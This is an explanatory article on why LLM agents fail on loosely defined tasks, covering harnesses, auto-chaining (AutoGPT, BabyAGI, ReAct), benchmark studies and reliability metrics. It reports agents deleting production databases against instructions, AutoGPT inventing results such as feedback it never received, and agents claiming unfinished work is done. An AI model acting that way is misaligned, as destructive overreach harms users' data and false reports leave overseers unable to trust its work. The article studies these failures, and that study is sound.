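# Why LLM agents are unreliable on loosely defined tasks: the limits of automatic chaining and hierarchical planning, and the guardrails that have been tried

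## What is an LLM agent, and what makes a task unstructured?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and repeating until it determines that the task is done. The LLM itself is a neural network that only takes in text and produces text. It can write a command to delete a file, but another program has to run the command. Well-known agents include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and test software. Others work in web browsers, search the scientific literature or operate a company's internal systems.

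The program that runs the commands is called the harness. It is the software around the model that builds the model's input, runs its tools, stores its notes and decides when to stop. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an LLM agent as a model coupled with a harness. They point out that the harness can still check, refuse or repair a command the model proposes before running it. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of about 1,500 papers, use "agent" only for the model and its prompting and treat the harness as separate. The wider definition suits questions of reliability better, because a model's command, such as one to delete a database, takes effect only if a harness runs it.

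### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company connects an agent to its database and an employee types "clean up the customer database". The harness gives the model one tool (an operation the model can request by name), which runs a database query and returns the result. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the phases of this kind of agent loop.

The harness first assembles the input from its standing instructions, the employee's request, a description of the tool, and whatever has happened so far, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a query that counts the rows in every table. The harness runs the query and adds the result to the text. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once, so the harness condenses the text if its length has passed a set threshold. This may lose a detail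 that matters later. The harness then begins the next turn.

A step is one action together with its result, and a trajectory is the full record of steps in a run. The model retains nothing between steps, so its only information about earlier steps is what the harness puts back into its input.

The loop ends when the model returns a final answer instead of requesting a tool. A harness may also stop a run at a time limit or after a fixed number of turns, but neither limit tests whether the work is correct. Unless someone has added a check, the only evidence that the task is done is the model's own claim that it is.

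The effect of the harness is clearest when the model stays the same. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) collects several such cases. On 50 programming tasks from a benchmark for mobile apps, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. Those scores represent roughly one task and six tasks, too few to give the sixfold gap much weight. In a larger comparison, with the same model and tasks, changing only a package of harness settings raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. Success and failure rates therefore measure the model and its harness together.

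### Chaining, planning in levels, and guardrails

Auto-chaining means feeding a model's output back to it as the next input, so that it sets and carries out its own next steps without a person. AutoGPT, an open-source program released in 2023, made the idea popular. Hierarchical planning divides the work between a planner, which splits the goal into subgoals, and an executor, which turns each subgoal into actions. For the database request, a planner might write "merge duplicate customers, correct malformed addresses, remove inactive accounts". The last subgoal is a guess, since nobody asked for inactive accounts to be removed, but an executor that follows the plan correctly will still delete them.

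A guardrail is a constraint or check outside the model's own judgement that limits, tests, stops or reverses what an agent does. Examples include a login that can read data but not delete it, and a test that must pass before a change takes effect. An instruction such as "never delete customer records" is not a guardrail in this sense. Gertler and colleagues class such instructions as guidance, which the model can see but no mechanism enforces. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database (the live one that a business runs on) although its instructions forbade this.

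### What makes a task unstructured

The idea of an unstructured task is older than language models. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Herbert Simon (1973) called a problem well structured to the extent that it has certain features. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, along with a mechanical way to apply it. Simon thought the boundary between well and ill structured problems was vague and fluid, and depended partly on the solver's abilities. An agent's solution is usually a state of some outside system, such as a database with certain rows in it, so testing it requires checking that system and not only the agent's final message.

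An unstructured environment is a setting where the goal, the permitted actions, the feedback or the test of success is partly unspecified. The goal may be vague, the set of permitted actions may be open, and feedback may be missing, late or hard to read. There may be no automatic test of success, so that a person has to judge. Conditions may also change during the run even if the agent does nothing, and some effects may be impossible to undo. A task can have some of these properties without the others.

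Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) turned ideas like these into a checklist of 16 "messiness" factors in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study from the evaluation organisation METR. A task counts as open to irreversible mistakes, for instance, if a fairly weak human practitioner would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score during the first half of the work. Another factor covers tasks in which the agent cannot easily tell whether its own action or something else caused an effect.

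For agents from 2023 to 2025, each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. The researchers chose factors they expected to trouble models, which probably inflates the figure. But their tasks were tidy, averaging 3.2 of 16 factors with none above 8, while they estimated that "write a good research paper" would have between 9 and 15. Agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, so messiness in this range lowered performance but did not stop it from improving.

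One of their side experiments supports Simon's point about the solver by showing that a change that makes a task harder for people can make it easier for an agent. The task was to find a fact in a folder of documents, and they made it messier by scrambling the file names and no longer naming the report that held the answer. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24. OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 50% of runs instead of 34%, because the original wording had led it to search for an abbreviation that did not appear in the files.

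### The same job, loose and bounded

The request to "clean up the customer database" has nearly all of these properties. A bounded version would be to copy the database, remove exact duplicates from the customer table in the copy, and report the number of rows before and after. Exact duplicates are rows that match in every column except the ID number.

| Property | "Clean up the customer database" | Remove exact duplicates from one table, in a copy, and report the row counts |
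|---|---|---|
| Goal | Could mean duplicates, old accounts, misspelt addresses or all of them | One stated end state |
| Permitted actions | Whatever the login allows, in any table | Deletions in one table of the copy |
| Feedback | A wrong deletion may surface weeks later, when a customer complains | Row counts, available at once |
| Conditions | Staff and customers edit records during the run | The copy stays still |
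| Effects | Permanent, unless a usable backup exists | Anyone can discard the copy and start again |
| Test of success | A person has to judge | A short script can compare the copy with the original |

An agent could delete the right number of rows but choose the wrong ones, so besides counting rows, the script must confirm that every distinct record in the original appears exactly once in the copy. This check is possible only because the original is still available.

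An agent given the bounded job keeps both "Jon Smith" and "John Smith" at the same address, though a sensible employee would have merged them. Bounding the job also shifts judgement from the agent to the person writing the request, who must decide beforehand to remove only exact duplicates. If that person does not know what is wrong with the database, the agent may reliably solve the wrong problem.

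Vague requests of this kind are common when people run computer systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle them, using 69 maintenance jobs such as deleting stale branches of code or clearing old files. For each job, the wording varied while the environment and the correct action stayed the same. No human approved the agents' individual actions. When the instruction named a unique target, agents changed the right thing and nothing else in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. This fell to 8.6% with the vaguest wording, where a phrase such as "the old one" could refer to several objects.

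The agents mostly acted without asking first. At that vaguest level, the combination of model and harness that acted least often still did so in 36.4% of runs, and the one that acted most often did so in 81.3%. Agents acted about as often when the instruction pointed to a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it pointed to a contained one (65.5%). The models included small ones (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini) alongside DeepSeek-v4, and stronger models may do better. But the pattern matches a 2026 incident that Ji and colleagues describe, in which an agent working on a test system at the company PocketOS reportedly deleted the production database and its backups.

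### Long tasks and loose tasks

Length and looseness are different properties of a task, though people often treat them as one when they speak of "long, open-ended tasks." Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential actions it requires, regardless of how clearly the task is stated. Removing exact duplicates from 400 tables, and running a comparison script after each, is long but tightly specified. "Delete the old backup" takes a single command, but if there are three backups, the request is loose because it doesn't specify which one to delete.

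In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that agents often fail even short tasks when the goal is unclear. They tested every combination of five models (from the GPT-5.6, DeepSeek-v4 and GLM-5.3 families) and four harnesses on 48 tasks, each limited to 300 seconds. With full instructions, 76.5% of runs succeeded, compared with 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5% when it was missing. In some of the failed runs, the agent reasonably asked a question but received no reply. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised the success rate for missing goals from 12.5% to about 37%.

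The oddest result concerns tasks with unstated rules, for example about which files an agent may open. Agents completed the work in 77.5% of these runs, about as often as with full instructions, but no run counted as a success because every completed run broke a rule the agent had never seen. The failures reflect a gap between the request and what the person wanted, so it would be harsh to call them incompetence. However, the agents seldom asked a question that could have closed that gap.

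A well-specified long task can become loose when information is removed from it. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted information from existing multi-step tasks and sorted the gaps by whether they concerned the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context. One example of a missing constraint is "List top customers", which does not specify whether "top" refers to revenue or to the number of orders. On tool-use tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could always solve within three attempts, deleting one piece of information reduced its success rate to 60.5%, and deleting two reduced it to 38.7%. When the model was given a tool for questioning a simulated user, the second figure rose to about 81%. Since the model and the underlying tasks were the same, most of the loss came from the missing information.

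In practice, longer tasks tend to be more loosely defined. Kwa, West and colleagues found few short tasks with high messiness scores in their collection, which makes it easy to mistake the effects of looseness for those of length, or the reverse.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all, while reliability also covers whether it does the task each time and how bad the outcome is when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues, drawing on aircraft and nuclear plant engineering, divide reliability into consistency across runs, robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, which they define as a limit on how severe failures get. A capable agent may lack any of these, and a weaker one may be thoroughly dependable within a narrow range of work.

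An average success rate hides the difference. Huang and colleagues give the example of two agents that both average 33%. One succeeds once in three runs on every task, while the other succeeds in all three runs on a third of the tasks and never on the rest. The first is arguably more capable, since it can do every task. But only the second is useful to someone who wants to delegate a task without supervising it, and only if they know which third it can do.

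The average success rate doesn't measure how severe the failures are either. If an agent gets the database job right 95 times in 100 in both versions, the five failures in the bounded version mean only discarding a copy and losing some computing time. In the loose version, one of the five may delete paying customers from the live system, and nobody may notice until the backups have expired. Few companies would accept the loose version, even though its success rate is the same.

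Many agents now plan before they act, write out their reasoning at each step and revise the plan as results come in. These methods should help, but the same agent given the same loose request may still do the job on one run and wreck a table on the next. This may be partly because the plan comes from the same model and the same request as the action it guides. If the request does not specify which accounts count as dead, for example, splitting it into subgoals will not supply that information. It has to come from the user, the data or a rule that someone has set.

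Gertler and colleagues describe a case that supports the same conclusion, in which a team at OpenAI used agents to build a product of about a million lines of code, none written by hand. Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked the tools and internal structure they needed to pursue high-level goals, so the team engineered the harness to fix this. This is one team's account, and it does not separate the effect of the improved harness from that of the model.

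## How do agents chain their own steps, and why did the first ones get stuck?

The first widely used auto-chaining systems, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, appeared in spring 2023 and ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both became known for repeating themselves, inventing results and running up bills. Later work has dealt with some of the causes better than others. Most agents since then use a pattern that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described five months before AutoGPT came out.

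### ReAct: reasoning between actions

ReAct, short for "reason and act", has a model alternate reasoning with action. In the earlier method of chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers but looks nothing up. In ReAct, it writes a thought, requests an action and receives the result, called an observation. On the customer database, the thought might be "some accounts have no orders, so check when they last logged in". The action is then a query for login dates, and the observation is the list of dates.

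In ReAct's notation, an agent at step *t* has a context c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, o_t), which contains all its observations and actions so far. Its policy π(a_t | c_t) gives the probability of each possible next action. ReAct enlarges the set of actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the set of all text the model could write. A thought is an action from *L*. It doesn't change the outside world or return an observation, and only adds text to the context that later actions can draw on. A plan in ReAct is therefore also text in the context, and the harness doesn't force the model to follow it.

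Yao and colleagues tested this with Google's PaLM-540B. On 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game, the best of six ReAct prompts succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. On WebShop, a simulated store with more than a million real products, ReAct bought exactly the right item in 40% of tasks, compared with 30.1% for acting without thoughts and 59.6% for human experts.

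Observations also reduce made-up facts and reasoning. The researchers read 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers to factual questions from each of two methods, chain-of-thought prompting and ReAct, which could search Wikipedia. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, and a frequent one was repeating the same thought and action. The researchers suspected this happened because they always took the model's most probable next word. They capped ReAct's runs on these questions at seven steps because more steps did not help.

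*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues from experiments that ReAct's gains on tasks like ALFWorld came from worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task, not from alternating thought and action. Even swapping in synonyms could hurt performance. If the paper is right, ReAct is unlikely to help as much with loosely defined work, where nobody has a closely matching example to put in the prompt.

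### The AutoGPT and BabyAGI loops

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023. The README of Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* called it "just an experiment" and invited anyone who got it to work in a complex business setting to share the results. A user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. Grootendorst, in *Decoding Auto-GPT*, sets out the cycle that followed, which in simplified form is:

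```
history = "I was created"
repeat:
    prompt = role + goals + rules + list of commands + history
    reply  = model(prompt)    # reasoning, plan, self-criticism, one command
    wait for the user's approval, unless already given
    if the command is task_complete: stop
    result = run(command)
    save reply and result
    history = model("summarise the saved steps")
```

Grootendorst traces the reply format to ReAct, with self-criticism added. Weng (2023) reproduces the standing instructions, which list 20 commands, including searching the web, writing a file, running a Python program and sending a tweet. The instructions contain no worked example of a complete run.

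BabyAGI came from Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, and had only 105 lines of code. It kept a to-do list and used the model in three roles, which LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* names as execution, task creation and task prioritisation:

```
tasks = [first task]
repeat forever:
    task   = take the first item from tasks
    result = model("do this task", objective, task, related results)
    save result
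    new    = model("create new tasks", objective, task, result, tasks)
    tasks  = model("rank these tasks", objective, tasks + new)
```

*BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Nakajima's original BabyAGI did not carry out the actions it wrote about. Given the task "email the ten largest customers", it would write text about emailing them, save it as the task's result and create further tasks from it. In ReAct's terms, the chain had thoughts but no observations. Other developers soon built versions that could act on the internet.

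### Why they got stuck

The best-known failure was repetition. In April 2023 a reviewer for Tom's Hardware asked BabyAGI to identify and write five Windows 11 tutorials. It listed five, wrote the first, then replaced the list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. AutoGPT users reported similar loops. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023), a blog post from the AI company Jina AI, cites tweets about agents still looping after a whole night.

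Many developers blamed memory. AutoGPT's instructions told the model that its short-term memory was limited to about 4,000 words and that it should save anything important to files. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* says that agents of this type keep their history only up to the token limit (a token is a word or part of one). Once the record of a finished subtask drops out, the prompt looks much as it did before the subtask began, and the model is likely to propose the same subtask again.

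Lost memory cannot be the whole explanation, because ReAct repeated itself in runs of at most seven steps, when the earlier steps were presumably still in its context. According to Xiao, AutoGPT also got stuck because it had few commands and GPT-4 was not good enough at breaking problems down into them, so in many situations the agent had no useful next step to find. Weng adds that models of the time struggled to adjust a plan after an unexpected error.

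AutoGPT also invented results. When the Tom's Hardware reviewer had it write a tutorial, it proposed testing the draft on a sample group of users. About ten seconds after the reviewer approved, AutoGPT reported that it had refined the tutorial "based on the feedback received", although the text had barely changed and, as far as the reviewer could tell, it had consulted nobody. In another session it claimed to have transferred files to a web server, although it had no login for one. AutoGPT saved the model's own statements alongside the real results of commands and summarised them together, so an invented result could easily enter the history as a fact that later steps relied on.

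AutoGPT was designed not to ask the user questions. Its instructions included the line "No user assistance", and none of its 20 commands put a question to the user. The reviewer asked for a website for a fictional design company and supplied almost no details. A human designer would have asked for more, but AutoGPT made up a team of experienced developers. It also wrote a privacy policy saying the company might collect personal data, although the reviewer had specified that it collected none. The user could type feedback at the approval prompt, but had to notice the problem first. By contrast, GPT-Engineer, a coding tool from the same period, first had the model list what was unclear and ask about one point at a time, according to Weng.

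Neither system had a dependable rule for stopping. BabyAGI's loop had no exit, and it prompted the model to create new tasks after every result, so the task list might never run out. AutoGPT could stop itself with the command task_complete, but no test checked whether it had finished. In continuous mode, according to the newsletter sudoapps, it stopped when the model judged that it had achieved its goal. The reviewer added "stop" to the agent's goals as a precaution.

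A simple check can catch the crudest loops. Weng describes one in Reflexion, a 2023 method that extended ReAct. The check detected runs of identical actions that kept producing the same observation, and Reflexion could then restart the attempt. It would have missed BabyAGI's tutorials because the wording of the list changed each time.

### What a long chain costs

Since the model retains nothing between steps, the harness has to send the history again at every step. Suppose the standing instructions take 1,000 tokens and each step adds 500 tokens of reasoning and results. The input is then 1,000 tokens at the first step, 1,500 at the second and 1,000 + 500(*k* − 1) at step *k*. Over *n* steps the total is

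1,000*n* + 250*n*(*n* − 1).

The second term grows with the square of *n*, so in a long run, doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the total input. The harness can avoid this by cutting old text once the input reaches a limit. The table compares the two approaches, using a limit of 6,400 tokens and GPT-4's 2023 price of $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens.

| Steps | Whole history sent each time | History cut to keep each input within 6,400 tokens |
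|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32,500 tokens ($0.98) | 32,500 tokens ($0.98) |
| 50 | 662,500 tokens ($19.88) | 288,100 tokens ($8.64) |
| 100 | 2,575,000 tokens ($77.25) | 608,100 tokens ($18.24) |

With the limit, cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, but from the twelfth step the agent loses part of its record. The early systems had to use one, because a full input would reach 50,500 tokens by step 100 and the standard GPT-4 had a context window of about 8,000. The designs that kept costs down therefore also made the agent more likely to lose the record of a finished subtask and repeat it at extra cost.

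Xiao estimated AutoGPT's cost by assuming that every step filled the context window, with 6,400 tokens of input and 1,600 of output. At $0.288 per step, a small task of 50 steps would cost $14.40. AutoGPT could not save a successful chain for reuse, so users had to pay again for every similar task, such as finding a Thanksgiving recipe after finding a Christmas one.

### An early controlled test

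Most of this evidence is anecdotal. In June 2023, Yang, Yue and He ran something closer to an experiment in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*. They tested AutoGPT-style agents on the first 50 WebShop tasks and 134 ALFWorld games, and gave each agent the goal, descriptions of the tools and one to three short examples of tool use. They compared these agents with imitation-learning models that other researchers had trained on demonstrations of the same tasks.

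| Agent | WebShop success | Share of WebShop purchases that were right | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24.0% | 35.3% | 48.5% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14.0% | 14.6% | 8.2% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12.0% | 14.0% | 7.5% |
| AutoGPT with Vicuna | 0% | No purchases | 0% |
| Imitation learning | 22.7% | 22.7% | 30.6% |

Yang and colleagues concluded that AutoGPT with GPT-4 beat the specialised models. Its lead on WebShop was about one task in 50. The ALFWorld result is more convincing, especially because AutoGPT was limited to 35 steps while its rival was allowed 50. Vicuna, a small open model, scored zero on WebShop because it could not produce replies in the required format.

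These tasks were well specified and had a short list of permitted actions, yet GPT-4 failed three quarters of the shopping tasks and bought the wrong item nearly twice as often as the right one. GPT-3.5 did worse. In ALFWorld, it had a recorded completion rate of 86.6% but a success rate of 7.5%, which suggests that it usually ended the game as if the task were done when it was not. The researchers ran each plain AutoGPT agent once, at a setting that makes a model's output nearly repeatable, so the figures give little indication of how much results varied between runs.

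In one variation, they showed the agent a suggestion at each step from the imitation-learning model, which in ALFWorld often proposed the same useless action repeatedly. GPT-4 mostly ignored these suggestions, but GPT-3.5 often followed them, and its successes fell from ten games to four. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that repetition in the input makes a weak model more likely to repeat itself.

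### What later work fixed, and what remains

*Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) still presents ReAct as a general way to combine reasoning with tools. The biggest change is that developers now train models for this kind of work, whereas the 2023 systems relied on prompts. Yao and colleagues found early evidence that training would help. When they only prompted two smaller PaLM models, ReAct was the worst of the four methods they compared. After they trained the models on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, it was the best, and the smallest model outperformed every prompting method used on a model almost eight times its size.

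Tool-use training also fixed much of the formatting trouble that made Vicuna fail. Many models now reason before acting without needing examples in the prompt. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, is now used for long tasks too. Chen and colleagues find that a single reward at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers have responded by also rewarding individual steps.

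Longer context windows and better summaries have made agents much less likely to forget a subtask they have just finished, though Chen and colleagues note that aggressive summarising still carries some risk to correctness. Together, all these changes have made the length of task that agents can complete grow roughly exponentially. Because they arrived over the same few years, the survey leaves open how much of the improvement came from models and how much from harnesses.

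Resending history now costs less, mainly because tokens are cheaper. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, puts the price of GPT-4-level capability at under a dollar per million tokens in *The Hidden Cost of Agentic AI*. At that price, the input for the 100-step run above would cost less than $2.60 instead of $77.25. But agents still resend their context at each step, and they now run for far longer.

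Other weaknesses of the 2023 agents persist in subtler forms. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues' list of typical failures on long tasks still included losing track of an earlier decision, drifting from the goal and declaring a half-finished job done. The last is the same problem AutoGPT had with task_complete, now in a much more capable system. Agents can now ask questions, which helped in tests by Pu and colleagues, but the agents Ji and colleagues tested often acted on vague instructions without asking.

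## How is an agent's reliability measured, and how reliable are agents now?

The simplest way to measure an agent's reliability is to give it each task several times and count the tasks it completes every time. Researchers also reword the task, make the agent's tools fail and ask the agent how confident it is. On these tests, agents from 2026 succeed much more often than those from 2024, but their reliability on open-ended tasks has improved only a little. The most detailed tests only cover models up to the first half of 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

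### One run and eight runs

Most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) report pass@1, the probability that a single run of a task succeeds, averaged over all the tasks. A stricter measure is pass^k, the probability that all *k* runs of the same task succeed. If there are *T* tasks, an agent solves task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and the runs are independent, then

pass@1 = (1/*T*) Σ *p*ᵢ

pass^k = (1/*T*) Σ *p*ᵢᵏ

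Suppose two agents both have a pass@1 of 60%. The first always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 40. The second has a 60% chance on each attempt at any task, so its chance of solving a given task eight times in a row is 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass^2 | 60% | 36% |
| pass^4 | 60% | 13% |
| pass^8 | 60% | 1.7% |
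| pass@8 (at least one of eight runs succeeds) | 60% | 99.9% |

Of the two agents in Huang and colleagues' example, only the steady one suits unsupervised work. If results are easy to check, the erratic agent may be the better choice, because eight attempts will almost always include a good one. But if each run changes a live database, the user can't run the agent eight times and keep only the best result.

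These two agents are the extremes. An agent with a pass@1 of 60% can have a pass^8 anywhere from 1.7% to 60%.

If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs at a task, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs in which every run succeeded, C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 54%. Estimating pass^8 takes at least eight runs of every task, and many evaluators run each task only once to save money.

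### τ-bench

The measure pass^k comes from the 2024 paper that introduced τ-bench (tau-bench), a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline and an online shop. The agent handles a request such as rebooking a flight, using tools that read and change a database, and must follow the company's rules. A simulated customer answers its questions. At the end, a program compares the database with the state it should be in, so a polite conversation that ends with the wrong booking counts as a failure.

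In that paper, Yao, Shinn and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single run but only about 25% on all eight runs. If GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. It must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others inconsistently.

GPT-4o is now several generations old, and the benchmark itself had problems. Rabanser and colleagues note that later researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so an agent could issue the correct refund and still fail. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the 26 sound tasks, accuracy rose substantially across agents, which suggests that faulty tasks caused some of the apparent unreliability.

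### Testing more than repetition

Pass^k measures reliability over repeated runs under the same conditions, which real users rarely provide. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence collected under those conditions. That evidence may no longer apply after a change to the prompt, the model or a tool. They would also count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the question to a person, whereas success in τ-bench depends only on the final database.

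Rabanser and colleagues varied the conditions. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026, on four dimensions of reliability.

| Dimension | What the researchers did | What they scored |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Whether the outcome, the actions and the cost stayed the same |
| Robustness | Made tool calls fail, changed data formats and reworded requests | Accuracy under the change, divided by normal accuracy and capped at 1 |
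| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 | How well its confidence matched its success |
| Safety | Had GPT-4o read the record of each run | How often the agent broke a rule, and how serious the breach was |

Their two benchmarks were the corrected set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that take web searches, file reading or programming to answer. GAIA's questions are conceptually simple for people, who typically get more than 90% right, and each has a short factual answer that a program can check. But an agent can search the whole internet and approach a question in many ways, so GAIA is much more open-ended than τ-bench, even though its test of success is strict.

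For the rewording test, GPT-4o rewrote each request five times in the style of a hurried user. A question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?", with a note asking for the latest census. To limit random variation between runs, the researchers set the models' temperature (the amount of randomness in choosing each word) to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Some variation remains even at zero, for example because rounding differs with server load.

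### The consistency formula

To score consistency of outcome, Rabanser and colleagues take the share of runs that succeeded on each task, *p̂*ₜ, and compute

C_out = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p̂*ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The steady agent above would score 1. The erratic agent's true score would be (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

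An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the formula measures only whether the outcome repeats, so the score means little without the success rate. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' online dashboard, the least accurate agent succeeded 16.7% of the time and scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, while the most accurate succeeded 80% of the time and scored 0.85, averaged over both benchmarks.

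Measured consistency is also somewhat too high, especially for erratic agents, because five runs are too few. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but in five runs its successes and failures will usually be uneven by chance, so it would score 0.2 on average.

An earlier preprint of the study had the opposite problem and understated consistency. Its formula used an estimate of variance that is always too large for a handful of pass-or-fail results, so any task without five identical outcomes scored 0. Four readers spotted the mistake, and the final version corrects it.

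### Reliability rose on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA

Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton, the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were clearly more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

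GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is more accurate and more consistent on τ-bench than on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 79.5% accuracy and a consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench, against 62.8% and 0.61 on GAIA. These consistency figures cover the agent's outcomes, actions and costs. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a consistency of 0.829 for outcomes alone.

That score can be turned into an approximate pass^2, because the consistency formula contains the average of *p̂*². Rearranging it gives

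pass^2 ≈ pass@1 − (1 − C_out)/4 = 0.795 − 0.043 ≈ 0.75

So GPT-5.5 would succeed twice in a row on roughly three quarters of these tasks, a few points below its single-run rate. An agent with the same average but an equal chance on every task would do so on 63%. GPT-5.5 is much closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one, at least on these 26 well-defined airline tasks. Its two-run figure is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 25%, which came from different tasks and eight runs.

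Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order in which they took them. Rabanser and colleagues interpret this as a sign that agents need more stable planning as well as better choice of actions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can find more ways to solve a problem and doesn't settle on the same one each time. This variation is harmless if every route works, and useful in brainstorming, but it makes the agent's actions harder to audit.

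Rewording hurt performance more than broken tools did. Most of the leading models coped with hurried phrasing on τ-bench, but several became much less accurate on GAIA. The researchers suggest that a slight misreading does limited damage when only a few actions are possible, whereas on the open web it can lead the agent to a different search, and later steps build on the mistake.

Most models scored close to 1 on the test with broken tools, but the test may have been too easy. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of calls. In their published pseudocode, the software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time, so the agent would meet an unrecovered error in only about 2% of its calls.

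Agents have become better at estimating how often they succeed, but not consistently better at telling which tasks they will fail. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and is right 70% of the time is accurate on average, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which results to check. On GAIA, agents' ability to separate successes from failures has stagnated, and in some of the newest models it has become worse. Any guardrail that relies on an agent to ask for help when it is unsure depends on this ability.

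Agents now break rules much less often. The most common breach on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and serious breaches were rare. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a high average.

### How much the study supports

Rabanser and colleagues say that τ-bench's greater structure is one possible explanation for its larger gains, but that the difficulty of the benchmarks and the way they ran the tests may also contribute. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 17 points lower on GAIA, so the two benchmarks differ in difficulty as well as in structure. A test could better isolate the effect of structure by keeping the task the same and varying only how precisely it is specified, as Pu and colleagues did when they deleted information from working tasks.

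The overall score also has limited room to rise. One third of it is robustness, on which all 15 agents score between 0.84 and 0.99. Another third is predictability, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so it depends partly on accuracy. An agent that is right 79.5% of the time and reports 79.5% confidence on every task would score 0.837, even though its confidence doesn't help distinguish successes from failures. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 on τ-bench, which is hardly better. "Small improvements in reliability" therefore fairly describes the overall score, but the separate measures are more informative, and the low outcome consistency is the most worrying of them.

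The researchers ran each benchmark with only one harness, and neither harness was a commercial product such as Claude Code or Codex. A better harness might change the results. The GAIA harness also leaked answers. Its files contained them, and the researchers found many cases in which an agent went straight to a website that hosted them. They fixed these leaks for the final version.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

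One could object that a separate science of reliability may be unnecessary if accuracy keeps rising. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can state 100% confidence every time and be right.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that the argument holds when accuracy is perfect, but reply that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. When accuracy is less than perfect, two equally accurate agents can still differ as much as the steady agent and the erratic one.

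Pass^8 can never be lower than pass@1 raised to the eighth power. An agent with 90% accuracy is therefore guaranteed a pass^8 of only 43%, while one with 99% accuracy is guaranteed 92%. This makes the objection strong for tasks that agents have nearly mastered, but much weaker for the open-ended work people most want to delegate, where accuracy is lower. Even a very high success rate doesn't limit how much damage the remaining failures can do.

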